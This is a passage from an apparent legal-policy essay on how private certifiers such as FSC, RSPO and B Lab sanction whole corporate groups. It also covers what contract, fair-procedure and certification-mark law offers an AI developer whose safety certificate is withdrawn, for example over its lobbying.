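A company can now appeal a decision on eligibility or scope if it believes that B Lab made a procedural error, got the facts wrong or misinterpreted a standard (B Lab, *What is the Appeal Process?*). An appeal is useful when the standard is specific, such as a 1% limit, but it would have helped Havas less, because it is hard to show that B Lab misread a standard as general as the Declaration.

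### The Forest Stewardship Council's list

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) writes standards for managing forests and for handling the wood that comes from them. Separate certifiers audit companies and issue the certificates, but a certificate holder also needs a licence agreement with FSC. Under its *Policy For Association* (2022), FSC can *disassociate* from the holder's corporate group, ending the licence agreement and every other contract with the group, even if all of the group's certified forests have passed their audits.

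The policy lists six unacceptable activities:

- illegal logging, or illegal trade in forest products
- violating customary or human rights in the forestry or forest products sector
- violating workers' core rights in that sector
- destroying the features that give a forest high conservation value
- converting natural forest to another use
- using genetically modified trees in forestry, except for research.

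These rules apply wherever the group operates, but they all concern forests or forest products. If a paper company's owners also run hotels and mistreat the cleaners, this policy gives FSC no grounds to act.

The corporate group includes companies that control the certificate holder, companies it controls, and its sister companies. FSC presumes control when one company owns more than half of another, unless there is evidence to the contrary. It also looks for less visible links, such as family ownership, shared managers and offshore owners. A supplier's conduct counts only if the group controls the supplier. In the policy's example of such control, a company is the sole buyer of a supplier's timber and can veto the supplier's management plan.

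FSC's approach ties a company's responsibility to its power to prevent harm, unlike B Lab's test of whether companies share a name. The match is imperfect, because if a parent company clears a forest, FSC also disassociates its certified subsidiary, which could not have stopped it.

Anyone may complain, but FSC investigates only if there is "substantial information", such as satellite images, official reports or corroborated news articles. Evidence that a company intends to clear a forest is not enough, although FSC may start monitoring the company. If the complaint overlaps with the requirements of a certificate, the certifier should deal with it first. According to FSC's web page *Policy for Association*, a panel can then keep the association, with or without conditions, or recommend disassociation, in which case FSC's board decides. If a company accepts conditions and misses the deadlines,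 FSC may disassociate from it.

A disassociated company that wants to return must go through a remedy process. An independent third party uses FSC's general framework to write requirements for how that company must repair the harm and prevent more. The requirements can also cover activities that the complaint didn't mention, if those activities might violate the policy too and FSC needs them resolved to trust the company again. Once the company has met the requirements and FSC has ended the disassociation, the company may apply for a new licence.

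The remedy process can also stall. In a notice listed by Earthsight, an organisation that investigates environmental crime, FSC announced that the process was suspended for Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), a large paper producer with which it had cut ties.

### IOI and the palm oil buyers

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) is a membership association that sets standards for producing palm oil. IOI, a Malaysian palm oil group, was a founding member and had a seat on the RSPO's board. In April 2015 the environmental group Aidenvironment complained about three IOI subsidiaries that ran plantations in Indonesia.

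In a letter of 14 March 2016, RSPO's complaints panel found that two of the subsidiaries had cleared land without environmental permits and had cleared more than the local authorities allowed (RSPO, 2016). It also found that the third had cleared 141 hectares of peat, although IOI knew that RSPO's criteria and Indonesian law prohibited this. The panel found one alleged breach of the certification rules inconclusive. It rejected a claim that two subsidiaries had failed to notify RSPO of new planting, because they had planted in 2009 and the duty to notify began in 2010.

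These were breaches of RSPO's own criteria, so the grounds for suspension were related to palm oil. But the suspension covered the whole group, including a refinery at Wormerveer in the Netherlands against which the panel had made no finding. It was to last at least until RSPO accepted an action plan from IOI and reviewers checked the conservation value assessments for the three plantations.

The board endorsed the suspension on 25 March, and it took effect on 4 April. RSPO's *Suspension of IOI Group's Certification* (2016) explains how the panel tried to protect IOI's customers. IOI could still deliver certified oil already in its tanks or in transit, provided nobody processed it further. With a trader's licence, it could buy certified crude oil from a competitor's mill, have another competitor refine it, and supply the refined oil to its own customers. A certified competitor could also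 hire IOI's refineries as contractors. The panel recognised that customers who depended on specialist products from Wormerveer might have no substitute.

IOI expected little damage because it could still sell its oil as uncertified. It told investors that the premium it would lose was less than 0.5% of its revenue, according to The Edge Malaysia. This estimate left out customers who would stop buying from IOI altogether. RepRisk, a company that rates business risks, names eight multinationals that announced they would do so, including Unilever, Nestlé, Mars and Procter & Gamble. The credit rating agency Moody's began to consider a downgrade. In July, the agricultural trader Cargill also suspended business with IOI, and a campaigner quoted in FoodNavigator-Asia's *Cargill suspends business with IOI following RSPO fallout* (2016) said IOI's share price had fallen 15% since the RSPO suspended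 its certification.

The suspension's identifiable cost to IOI in April to June 2016 was probably a few million ringgit, although customers who left may have cost it more later. Reuters' *Malaysian Palm Producer IOI Posts Quarterly Loss* (2016) reported a net loss of 59.6 million ringgit ($14.8 million) for the quarter, against a profit of 108.7 million a year earlier, and linked it to both currency losses and the suspension. The Star's *IOI Corp swings into the red in Q4 on forex loss* (2016) reported that profit in IOI's manufacturing business, excluding losses on currency contracts and other derivatives, fell from 74.6 million ringgit to 63.4 million. IOI attributed most of that fall to lower margins on oleochemicals and only part of it to the suspension, which had hurt its sales of specialty oils and fats.

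Havas seems to have lost even less. DeSmog found no immediate commercial effect of the withdrawal. One campaign group had already cancelled a contract with a Havas agency in New York in September 2023 because of the Shell contract itself.

### The suit in Zurich

On 9 May 2016, IOI Group announced that it had challenged its suspension by the RSPO board in a Swiss court (*IOI Challenges RSPO Board's Suspension Decision in Swiss Court*, 2016). It filed just within the 30 days that Swiss law allows for challenging an association's decision. According to Food Business News, IOI argued that the penalty was out of proportion to the panel's findings. The case had to start with a conciliation hearing before a justice of the peace, and IOI could sue formally only if that failed.

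On 6 June 2016, IOI Group announced that it was dropping its legal challenge to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) (*IOI Withdraws Legal Challenge Against RSPO Board's Decision*, 2016). FoodNavigator-Asia reported that customers and campaigners had criticised the company for suing. The case ended there, so no Swiss judge decided whether RSPO could suspend a whole group for breaches by three subsidiaries.

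In the same announcement, IOI promised to adopt RSPO Next, a stricter certification system that the panel's letter had not mentioned. IOI called this voluntary, and its customers may have wanted it more than RSPO did. Still, the suspension had led IOI to accept stricter criteria than the ones it had broken.

RSPO lifted the suspension on 8 August. Its *Update on the status of IOI Group's certification* (2016) said that IOI had met the conditions, but that independent experts would check on the ground whether the company was carrying out its plan. If they found significant failures, the panel would advise the board to suspend the certificates again. Greenpeace's *Update for palm oil buyers re IOI* (2016) objected that the panel had voted by a narrow majority, before IOI had taken any meaningful action on the plantations. The disagreement arose partly because RSPO's conditions asked for an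 accepted plan and reviewed documents, which a company can provide before it has restored any peat.

### Can a label launder a group's reputation?

FSC says it judges whole groups so that no one associates its name with destructive forestry. This concern is reasonable because a company chooses which of its operations to submit for certification and will normally submit the best. It can put the logo in its advertising while clearing forests elsewhere, and a buyer may trust the whole group because of one well-run plantation. A scheme owner that looked only at the plantation would help the group mislead people, even if every certificate was accurate.

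The argument depends on what buyers think the label means, and neither FSC's policy nor B Lab's explanation includes evidence about that. In *Raskin*, Justice Or addressed a similar worry by limiting the certificate to the food. That approach would work fairly well for a certificate that traces timber from forest to shop. It works less well for B Corp status, which is supposed to describe the whole company, so a company's clients are at least relevant.

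A published rule warns a company in advance, but it can still be used to control conduct unrelated to what customers think they are buying. The Jerusalem rabbinate's written ban on belly dancing is an example. FSC reduces this problem by giving disassociation its own name and procedure, so a buyer can learn that FSC objects to a corporate group's conduct without concluding that the timber failed an audit. Havas's agencies, by contrast, lost their certification outright, as they might have for failing B Lab's assessment.

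Campaigners can also pressure a scheme owner, and vague rules make this easier. Aidenvironment's complaint about IOI contained factual claims, which the panel could check and partly reject. In the Havas case, nobody disputed that the group worked for Shell, and B Lab had to decide whether its values allowed this. B Lab had no threshold to apply, so it is hard to know how much the number of complainants mattered. Clean Creatives credits "sustained pressure" for the result, but a campaign has an obvious reason to claim that its pressure worked.

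Vague rules also make selective enforcement hard to detect. Shortly before the Havas decision, Clean Creatives reported five more certified agencies that had worked for fossil fuel clients. If B Lab treated them differently, a case-by-case approach would make it hard to tell whether it had a good reason. A scheme owner may prefer to spare its largest members. The Edge Markets pointed out that RSPO certified about 21% of the world's palm oil and would have a "volume problem" if it removed IOI and another large producer. RSPO's chief executive, Darrel Webber, replied that suspensions were part of what made the label credible.

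### Notice, definition and proportion

A clause on wider conduct should name the activities it covers and define whose activities count, as FSC's list and definition of control do. A scheme owner that meets a new kind of misconduct can add it to the list and give existing holders time to comply. This answers the usual objection that nobody can foresee every kind of misconduct, which is also the defence of the certifiers' reputation clauses. For example, B Lab could have announced a limit on work for oil companies in late 2023 and removed the Havas agencies if the group still exceeded it a year later.

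The rule should also have been in effect before the conduct occurred. FSC applies the previous version of its policy to violations that occurred before the current one took effect, and RSPO's panel did much the same for IOI's planting in 2009.

Customers need notice too. IOI's customers had ten days between the board's endorsement and the suspension. When a certifier loses its accreditation, RSPO keeps the certifier's certificates valid for 90 days so that holders can find another certifier. The longer period protects holders who have done nothing wrong, but IOI's customers had not cleared any peat either. The permission to sell existing stock gave those customers some of the same protection without letting IOI produce more certified oil.

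Proportion is the hardest of these to get right. RSPO could have suspended only IOI's Indonesian operations, which would have spared the Dutch refinery and its customers. But IOI might then have had little reason to settle quickly, since much of its motive came from losing buyers. IOI's record also supported a heavier sanction, because RSPO (2011) had already found the company in breach of the RSPO code after complaints that included a dispute over customary land in Malaysia.

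A group-wide sanction is easier to justify when the parent controls the offending unit and can end the sanction by correcting specific faults. The scheme owner should therefore set the conditions for the company's return when it imposes the sanction. FSC can add new issues during the remedy process, which may be necessary when an investigation uncovers further harm, but this power also lets FSC ask for more when the company is least able to refuse.

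## Contract terms and fair procedure: doctors, orthodontists and colleges

A company that wants to challenge a private certifier usually has to start with the contract it signed. IOI dropped its suit before a judge ruled on RSPO's powers. But English and Californian judges have decided many disputes about similar powers in leases, employment contracts and insurers' lists of approved doctors, and much of their reasoning would probably apply to certificates too.

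A contract can limit the certifier to a list of grounds for withdrawal, such as a failed audit or unpaid fees. It can leave the decision to the certifier's discretion, as PwC's "sole opinion" reputation clause does, or let the certifier end the agreement without a reason after a notice period. A contract can also combine listed grounds with both of these broader powers, so a certifier that cannot prove a listed ground may be able to rely on a broader clause.

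### Listed grounds

If the list of grounds for withdrawal is complete, a certifier that withdraws a certificate for any other reason breaks the contract. The parties are more likely to argue about whether a listed ground existed. For example, a certifier might withdraw a certificate after an investigation wrongly finds serious misconduct.

The California Supreme Court considered this problem for employers in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall Internat., Inc.* (1998), a case about an implied promise to dismiss an employee only for good cause. It held that a jury should ask whether the employer had "a fair and honest cause or reason", rather than whether the employee had committed the misconduct. A judge might give a certifier the same latitude, because a certifier also has to act on what its investigators find. This would protect a certifier that made an honest mistake, but not one that cited misconduct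 it didn't believe in to punish the company for something else.

### Discretion in English law

The leading English case on contractual discretion is *Braganza v BP Shipping*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Renford Braganza, chief engineer on a BP oil tanker, disappeared from the ship, and BP refused to pay his widow death benefits (Casemine, *Establishing Reasonableness in Contractual Fact-Finding*). The contract excluded the benefits if BP formed the opinion that he had killed himself. BP's investigators concluded that he had, and senior managers adopted their conclusion.

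The majority found for the widow. Suicide is inherently improbable, so BP should have asked whether its evidence was strong enough to overcome that improbability, and there were no positive signs that Braganza had been suicidal (JHA's *Supreme Court sets standard of review of contractual decisions*). According to The In-House Lawyer's *Contractual discretion*, BP lost because it had not taken relevant matters into account, though the court did not find its decision arbitrary or perverse.

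The judges took this test from administrative law, where it is known as *Wednesbury* unreasonableness after a 1948 case. Under its two limbs, a court asks whether the decision-maker considered the right matters and left out the wrong ones, and whether the result was so unreasonable that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached it. Earlier contract cases had mostly used the language of arbitrary or perverse results, which Lady Hale pointed out was not a precise version of the test, as St John's Chambers' *Rationality Reasonableness and Abuse* (2018) explains. Varuhas (2017) wrote in *Judicial Review beyond Administrative Law* that the ruling went a long way towards settling a long debate about how far these principles apply to contracts. Lord Neuberger agreed that courts should review such decisions as they review administrative ones, but he dissented because he thought BP had enough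 evidence.

The limb about relevant matters helps a certificate holder most, because a judge who finds that the certifier acted on an unrelated ground can set the decision aside without finding the result absurd. The Israeli court applied a similar rule in *Raskin*, but here the judge determines what is relevant from the contract instead of a statute. A certifier can therefore make more matters relevant by drafting the contract more broadly.

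The Court of Appeal had set a limit two years earlier in *Mid Essex v Compass* (2013). An English hospital trust had hired Compass to provide food and other services. If the service was poor, the trust could award "service failure points" and deduct money from its monthly payments. Local Government Lawyer's *Articles of good faith* reports that the High Court held the trust had broken an implied term not to use this power arbitrarily. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision.

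Fenwick Elliott's *Mid-Essex Hospital Services NHS Trust v Compass Group UK and Ireland Ltd* explains why Compass did not need an implied term. The contract fixed how many points each failure earned and how much the trust could deduct. The trust's only choice was whether to make the deduction, so nobody could criticise it for taking the full amount. If it took more than the contract allowed, it broke an express term.

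A&O Shearman's *Limitation of contractual discretion and good faith* (2013) contrasts this with a discretion that requires the decision-maker to make an assessment that takes both sides' interests into account. A reputation clause probably gives a discretion of this kind, since the certifier has to judge whether the holder's conduct harms its reputation. A clause that lets either party leave on 30 days' notice requires no assessment and looks much more like an absolute right. English law has no general duty of good faith that would limit its use, as RPC's *Court of Appeal's opinion on good faith clauses* (2013) notes.

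Many clauses are harder to classify. Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* describes a "lukewarm reception" for the 2015 decision in disputes between businesses, and continuing uncertainty about where a discretion ends and an absolute right begins. According to Estates Gazette's *When are contractual terms subject to a Braganza duty?*, the danger of abuse is greater when one party has much more power than the other. That imbalance is smaller for an AI company with its own legal department than it was for the engineer's widow in *Braganza*.

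### Good faith in California

Unlike English law, California law reads a duty of good faith and fair dealing into every contract. In *Carma v. Marathon* (1992), the California Supreme Court explained what this duty adds to a contract and its limits.

Carma rented commercial space from Marathon. The lease required Carma to ask Marathon before passing the space to another tenant, and Marathon could respond by ending the lease, dealing directly with the new tenant and keeping any profit. When Carma asked, Marathon ended the lease because the space had become worth more than the rent. Carma argued that good faith required Marathon to have a reasonable objection to the new tenant before ending the lease.

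The court accepted that a party with discretionary power over another's rights must use it in good faith. Objectively unreasonable conduct can breach this duty even when nobody has been dishonest. But the judges knew of no reported case in which the duty had prohibited something a contract expressly permitted. The lease permitted what Marathon did, and both parties could have foreseen that a landlord would use the clause for profit.

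The opinion cites an earlier case, *Gerdlund*, about a sales agreement that either side could end "at any time and for any reason". The appeal court in that case refused to add a requirement of good cause. A certifier with a similar clause could rely on both decisions.

*Carma* also limits the duty of good faith to protecting the contract's own promises, not "some general public policy interest" unconnected with the contract's purpose. A developer could not win merely by showing that companies ought to be free to express political views. It would have to argue that the contract exists to tell customers about the developer's safety procedures, and that the certifier defeated this purpose by withdrawing the certificate for a reason unrelated to those procedures.

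Contracts that grant "sole and absolute discretion" make this argument harder. The novelist Clive Cussler had such a right to approve changes to the screenplay of *Sahara*, and the film's producer sued him over how he used it. The Recorder (2011) reported that the appeal court cited *Carma* for the rule that the implied duty cannot change a contract's express terms. California courts might treat PwC's "sole opinion" wording the same way.

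### The orthodontist and the only societies that counted

Contract law therefore gives little protection to a company that has agreed to termination without cause. California also has a common-law doctrine called *fair procedure*, which requires some private bodies to decide rationally and to hear the person affected. This duty does not depend on the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so they might be able to use it.

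Leon Pinsker was a licensed dentist who practised orthodontics in Long Beach. California had no separate licence for orthodontists, so he needed no further approval to practise. But a national association and its regional and local branches set the profession's standards, and membership was at least very helpful for obtaining the only recognised certificate in the specialty. The local branch rejected Pinsker's applications for membership in 1960 and 1961 without giving official reasons.

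The society suspected that Pinsker shared patients with his partner, Max Schleimer, who had not taken the required postgraduate courses. Its code of ethics prohibited members from delegating orthodontic work to a "less qualified" person. Pinsker said he had stopped sharing patients once he learned of the objection, but the society did not let him show this. Before the final vote, its secretary had asked two local orthodontists about Pinsker's office while waiting for lunch. They told him that at least one of Pinsker's colleagues still worked there, which did not show whether Pinsker and Schleimer still shared patients.

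In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Soc. of Orthodontists* (1969), the societies first argued that no court could review their decision to reject Pinsker, because he earned a good living without them. The California Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that membership was not strictly an economic necessity, but called it a "practical necessity" for an orthodontist who wanted to reach the top of the specialty. The societies presented themselves to the public as the only bodies recognised to set the specialty's standards, so they had a duty to consider his application fairly and to show cause for rejecting it.

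The case returned to the court five years later, and in *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974) the court held that such a body's decision must be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair". The society's procedure had been unfair. It should have told Pinsker what it suspected and given him a meaningful chance to answer, in writing or in person. It did not have to hold anything like a trial, although in *Salkin v. California Dental Assn* (1986) the California Court of Appeal cited authorities that also gave the accused a right to cross-examine accusers.

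The society did better on the substance. Schleimer held a state licence and had met the societies' membership requirements in 1957, but the court still let the societies treat him as less qualified. The judges thought professionals knew more than courts about what orthodontists should study, so the court would strike down a rule only if it was patently arbitrary or contrary to public policy.

One precedent in the 1974 opinion shows what that exception covers. In *Bernstein* (1956), a medical society expelled a doctor for criticising a colleague's work during legal proceedings, and an appeal court held the expulsion unlawful. The public needs doctors to be able to give evidence about each other's mistakes, even if the society had a real interest in courtesy among its members.

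The doctrine may also protect a certificate holder more than an applicant. In *Ezekial v. Winkley* (1977), the California Supreme Court applied fair procedure to a hospital that had dismissed a trainee surgeon. The judges reasoned that someone who already has an important benefit may have legal protection that a first-time applicant lacks.

### Dr Potvin's contract

Unlike these two disputes, *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000) centered on a clause that allowed termination without cause. The California Supreme Court decided the case 4–3.

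Louis Potvin was an obstetrician with more than 35 years in practice. In 1990 the insurer MetLife put him on two lists of preferred doctors, along with about 16,000 others. Their agreement let either side leave at any time, "with or without cause", on 30 days' notice. In July 1992, MetLife wrote that it was removing him. When he pressed for an explanation, it repeated that it did not need one, but added that he failed its malpractice standard, which excluded any doctor who had faced more than two suits or had paid more than $50,000 in total to resolve them. Four patients had sued Potvin, all before he joined the lists. Three had abandoned their claims and the fourth had settled for $713,000.

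Potvin claimed that the removal destroyed most of his practice. He had to tell other insurers about it, and they dropped him too. Physician groups that relied on MetLife's checks rejected him, and colleagues on its lists stopped sending him patients. Losing a certificate can harm a company in the same way if insurers and customers rely on the certificate instead of making their own checks.

The majority held that a without-cause clause is unenforceable to the extent that it would remove a right to fair procedure. But the court did not decide whether Potvin had that right, and returned the question to the trial court. MetLife would have a duty of fair procedure only if it had "power so substantial" that removal significantly impaired an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in a particular area. Potvin's own lost income was relevant evidence, but not conclusive.

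Justice Janice Rogers Brown, writing for the three dissenters, thought the parties should keep to their contract. She argued that MetLife had a sensible business reason to prefer doctors with few malpractice suits, and that it would lose business if patients disagreed. She also objected that an insurer could not predict whether a court would find its power substantial enough to require a hearing, so it would have to give one to every doctor it wanted to remove or stop removing doctors.

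Unpredictability is a real drawback, but it would be smaller for a certifier that follows ISO/IEC 17065 or ISO/IEC 17021-1, since both standards already require an appeal process. The certifier would mainly have to state its reason and hear the holder before the decision took effect. Potvin said in Relias Media's *Deselection case great for doctors, bad for insurers* that "firing without cause is the master gag clause". He thought the unstated reasons were the danger, because fear of removal kept doctors quiet.

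### Could an AI company use the doctrine?

A private body must follow fair procedure when it affects the public interest and has enough power over people's ability to work. For an AI developer, the equivalent test would probably be whether an ordinary, competent developer could still sell its models in the relevant market after losing the certificate. A developer would not meet this test just by showing that its own loss was large.

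The developer's case would be strongest if one certifier controlled access to the market. This could happen if a law gave legal protection only to certificate holders and recognised a single certifier, or if all the major insurers required the same certificate. The 1969 decision would help the developer, because Pinsker did not have to prove that he needed membership to earn a living. The certifier's public claims would also count. The judges in *Potvin* quoted an article that listed a body's representations to the public, its bargaining power and legislative recognition among the reasons to impose duties on it.

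But the decisions concern people who need to earn a living, and courts might not extend them to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The majority in *Potvin* also limited its holding to insurers that remove individual doctors from their lists. A large developer can negotiate its contract, hire another certifier, or sell to customers who know its products well enough to ignore the certificate. If several certifiers compete and customers accept any of them, the claim would probably fail.

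Being a company should not in itself prevent a developer from claiming a right to fair procedure. The California Supreme Court has heard a dispute over the American Dental Association's disciplinary rules brought by an organisation, and federal courts have recognised a similar duty towards colleges, some of them run for profit. A smaller developer that depends on one certificate could have a better claim than a large one. The doctrine also covers more than expulsions. In *Delta Dental Plan of California v. Banasky*, the California Court of Appeal held that dentists were entitled to fair procedure in a dispute over how an insurer set their customary fees.

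### Colleges and deference to accreditors

A company that can invoke fair procedure still has to persuade a judge to disagree with an expert body. American college accreditors show how hard this is. They are private organisations, but students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited colleges, so a college that loses accreditation may soon have to close.

The Professional Massage Training Center was a single-subject school in Springfield, Missouri, first accredited by ACCSC in 2000. When the school applied for renewal in 2010, ACCSC visited twice, put it on probation twice, and invited written replies each time. In 2012, ACCSC's commission voted 12–0 against renewal because of problems with management turnover, library resources and checks on teachers' qualifications. An appeals panel upheld the decision.

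The school sued. After a four-day trial, a federal judge found that ACCSC's standards were vague and that bias had influenced its decision. He awarded the school $429,016.62 and ordered ACCSC to restore its accreditation. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed both orders in *Professional Massage Training Center, Inc. v. Accreditation Alliance of Career Schools* (2015). It held that the judge had wrongly made the accreditation decision himself, when he should have asked only whether the accreditor's decision was arbitrary or unreasonable and whether substantial evidence supported it. It said courts should concentrate on whether an accreditor had fair rules and followed them.

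The appeals court wrote, however, that accreditors have "life and death power" over colleges and may not use it to pursue "personal agendas" or "go off on some ideological toot". A college that could prove an accreditor had acted because of a political dispute would therefore have a much better case than the massage school, which was arguing about the quality of its management.

Whiteford's *The 4th Circuit Reaffirms Judicial Deference to Accreditation Agencies* (2015) describes the ruling as significant for certification organisations too. The court's reasoning about expertise would apply to them, since judges are no better at evaluating an AI developer's safety tests than at evaluating a massage course. The source of the legal duty is harder to transfer, because the Fourth Circuit relied partly on Congress's decision to make accreditation a condition of student aid, and on a statute that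 sends accreditation disputes to federal courts. Unless Congress gives AI certifiers a similar role, a developer would have to rely mainly on state law.

City College of San Francisco had more success in *People ex rel. Herrera v. ACCJC* (2015). Its accreditor decided in 2013 to end the college's accreditation. The city attorney, Dennis Herrera, sued the accreditor under California's unfair competition law, and a state judge barred it from carrying out the decision before trial. The judge later found that the accreditor had broken procedural rules, partly because it had not let the college respond to some of the faults behind the decision. He ordered the accreditor to hear the college's responses and reconsider, but did not overturn the decision himself.

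### A certificate withdrawn over lobbying

Suppose a private certifier attests that an AI developer follows its published safety procedures. The developer lobbies against a state bill that would make such certificates compulsory. The certifier, which supports the bill, withdraws the certificate because of the lobbying, although the developer's procedures have not changed.

If the contract lists the grounds for withdrawal and lobbying isn't among them, a certifier that withdraws certification over lobbying breaks the contract under both English and Californian law. The certifier would probably look for a listed ground instead, such as an overdue correction to some paperwork. The developer could answer that this was a pretext, and under the approach in *Cotran* a Californian court would ask whether the listed ground was the certifier's honest reason. Evidence that the certifier had tolerated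 the same fault in other companies would help the developer. The contract claim fails, however, if lobbying against safety laws is a listed ground.

The dispute would be closer if the contract let the certifier withdraw the certificate when it believes the holder has damaged the certifier's reputation. In England, the developer would argue under *Braganza* that its political views are irrelevant to a certificate about safety procedures. The certifier would reply that the clause makes its reputation relevant, and that customers will doubt a safety certificate held by a company that fights safety laws. The certifier might win if it had evidence of this, such as complaints from customers. If it had only its own annoyance, it would be in much the same position as BP in *Braganza*. In California, the developer would argue that withdrawal over lobbying defeats the contract's purpose, but this argument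 would be weaker if the contract gave the certifier "sole and absolute discretion".

If the contract allows termination without cause, the developer probably has no contract claim in England or California. An English judge would probably treat the clause as an absolute right, and a California judge would follow *Carma*. The First Amendment does not help, because it restricts the government and the certifier is private. Trademark and competition law might offer other claims.

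Fair procedure could still help the developer in California, if it can show that the certifier has enough market power. The certifier would have to state its reason and give the developer a chance to respond. Once the certifier admitted that its reason was the developer's lobbying, the developer could cite *Bernstein*, since a company that argues against a bill is taking part in a public process, as the doctor in that case did when he criticised his colleague. The same argument might defeat a contract that lists lobbying as a ground for revocation. The analogy is good but imperfect, because courts have a special interest in protecting what witnesses tell them.

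Even the narrower rule that Justice Brown discussed in her dissent might protect the developer. In *Harper v. Healthsource* (1996), the New Hampshire Supreme Court let an insurer remove doctors without cause unless it acted in bad faith or for a reason contrary to public policy. Applied to certifiers, this rule would leave ordinary terminations alone but allow a challenge in the lobbying case. But under *Harper* the doctor has to discover the insurer's reason, and a careful certifier would not put its own reason in writing.

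### What a court could order

*Damages* are most realistic when the certifier has broken a contract that lists the grounds for revocation and the developer can point to particular sales it lost. They are worth less if the contract lets the certifier end the agreement without cause. A developer given too little notice could probably recover only a few weeks' losses, because the certifier could have lawfully ended the agreement after those weeks. A breach of the duty of good faith normally allows only contract damages, not the larger sums available for a civil wrong. The California Supreme Court refused those larger sums in *Cates* (1999), a dispute over a construction bond. Pinsker also claimed damages, but the trial court found that he had not proved any, and he did not appeal that finding.

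*A permanent order to restore the certificate* is unlikely if the certifier still has to judge whether the developer qualifies. The Fourth Circuit criticised the trial judge for ordering accreditation as well as for the large award. English courts are also reluctant to replace the decision-maker that the parties chose. An order would be easier to justify if the developer had just passed a full audit and the certifier admitted that lobbying was its only reason for revoking the certificate, since no technical question would remain.

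Pinsker and City College each obtained a fresh decision. Under this remedy, the court sets the withdrawal aside and tells the certifier to decide again after hearing the holder, without relying on any reason the court has ruled out. The certifier can still withdraw the certificate for a better reason. The California Supreme Court told the orthodontists that they could reject Pinsker again if a fair hearing showed that he had gone on sharing patients.

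The most valuable order may be an interim injunction, which keeps the certificate in force while the case continues. The massage school obtained one in 2012, three years before it lost its case. Without one, a developer could win only after its certificate would have expired. A management-system certificate normally lasts three years, and Pinsker, who sued in August 1962, did not get his order for a fresh decision until September 1974.

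## Certification marks and market power: organic food, gas burners and copper fittings

A company with no contract claim may still have a claim under trademark law. An ordinary trademark, such as Boeing, identifies a product's maker, while a *certification mark*, such as the UL safety mark on electrical goods, shows that the product meets a standard set by someone other than its maker. The owner of an ordinary trademark can usually refuse to let anyone else use it, but in the United States the owner of a registered certification mark must offer it to every business that meets the standard. Fromer (2017), in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)*, compares this duty to compulsory licensing.

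The duty comes from section 14(5) of the Lanham Act, the main American trademark statute. U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* allows a certification mark's registration to be cancelled if the owner does not control how others use the mark, makes or sells the certified goods itself, allows the mark to be used for anything other than certifying, or "discriminately refuses to certify or to continue to certify" goods or services that meet the standard. The words "continue to certify" cover the withdrawal of a certificate.

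The first ground creates the opposite risk from the last, because an owner that never removes its mark from substandard products can also lose the registration. Fromer gives the example of a "Made in USA" mark whose owner granted it without checking where the goods came from.

### Refusing a product that meets the standard

Alaska's Division of Agriculture owns the mark ALASKA GROWN, for plants that are grown in the state and meet its quality standards. After Alaskans voted to legalise marijuana, the division declined to certify it because it might lose its federal funding. Rubin (2019), in *Missing the (Certification) Mark*, thinks this reason is sensible but conflicts with section 14(5), since the plants were grown in Alaska regardless of the funding. Colorado avoided this problem by stating in the registered standard for its own mark that certified goods must not "consist of, or relate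 to marijuana".

Both states wanted to keep their marks off the same product, but only Colorado's growers could have learned this from the standard. The statute therefore protects a company only from reasons that the certifier did not publish.

A vague standard makes even this protection uncertain. Jezebel, a kosher restaurant in Manhattan, opened in 2012 under a local rabbi's supervision and later applied for the OU mark of the Orthodox Union, the largest American kosher certifier. According to Fromer, the Union had no complaint about the food but objected to the name, which belonged to a biblical princess who encouraged idol worship. It offered to certify the restaurant if the owners changed the name. They renamed it JSoho, and it closed less than a year later, though it had also switched chefs and received mixed reviews.

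The Union's own website said that the OU logo on packaged food "relates only to the kosher status of the food" and not to the wording on the label. But the standard in its trademark registration requires little more than that its rabbis supervise production, so the Union could argue that they had always considered a restaurant's name. Fromer also suggests that people who choose a kosher restaurant may want suitable surroundings as well as kosher food. If that was the Union's reason, it could have published a rule about names before Jezebel applied.

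### How the trademark tribunal reads the rule

Rubin describes the law on certification marks as underdeveloped. Most of the cases concern people who used a mark without permission, and judges have treated those much like ordinary trademark disputes.

In 2012 a watch manufacturer asked the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which hears petitions to cancel marks, to cancel SWISS and SWISS MADE, which belong to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry. The manufacturer argued, among other things, that the Federation had no need to require watchmakers to put the movement in its case and inspect the finished watch in Switzerland. The board rejected this argument, saying it did not matter whether the board or anyone else "likes the standards, or sees the need for them", provided that the Federation offered the marks to everyone who met them.

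The owner can also change its standards. Swiss rules once required at least half the value of a watch's movement to come from Swiss parts. The minimum is now 60%, and small watchmakers that import cheaper parts feared the change would exclude them. The American registration did not need to change, because it specifies only that the watches come from Switzerland. Rubin points out that an owner may not materially alter the statement in its registration, but this rule restricts only owners whose statements are detailed. When owners renew their registrations, the trademark office asks for a copy of any revised standards but doesn't ask them to justify the changes.

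A company also has to prove that the certifier treated it differently from others. Fromer describes David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson's study of American film ratings. These ratings are certification marks owned by the Motion Picture Association of America, whose members are the major studios. Waguespack and Sorenson compared the ratings with scores from an independent website that counts sex, violence and profanity. Among films with middling scores, those from the major studios were 24.2% less likely than those from independent producers to receive a restrictive R rating. The gap fell to 7.1% after they allowed for the independents' preference for controversial material.

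Anyone can check for favouritism by watching the films, but an AI developer that suspected similar favouritism would need to see its competitors' private audit reports. Fromer proposes that certifiers publish their decisions with reasons, invite comments before changing a standard, and submit to random government audits. Published reasons would help a developer most, because the developer could compare its case with earlier ones without seeing anyone's confidential test results.

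### Who can petition, and what they win

Anyone who believes that a registration damages them can petition to cancel it at any time under section 14(5), and so can the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. A certifier may be unable to prevent such petitions by contract. In *Idaho Potato Commission v. M & M Produce* (2003), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a licence term that barred a potato packer from challenging the Idaho commission's certification marks.

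As Rubin explains, the only remedy under section 14 is cancellation of the mark's registration, so a company that wins gets no damages and no order to certify its product. The certifier can keep refusing the company, and it can usually keep using its logo because American law also protects unregistered marks, though with weaker remedies. If cancellation did weaken the mark enough for anyone to copy it, customers would soon learn nothing from seeing the logo. Rubin expects that an Alaskan grower who still hoped to use ALASKA GROWN would not try to destroy the mark.

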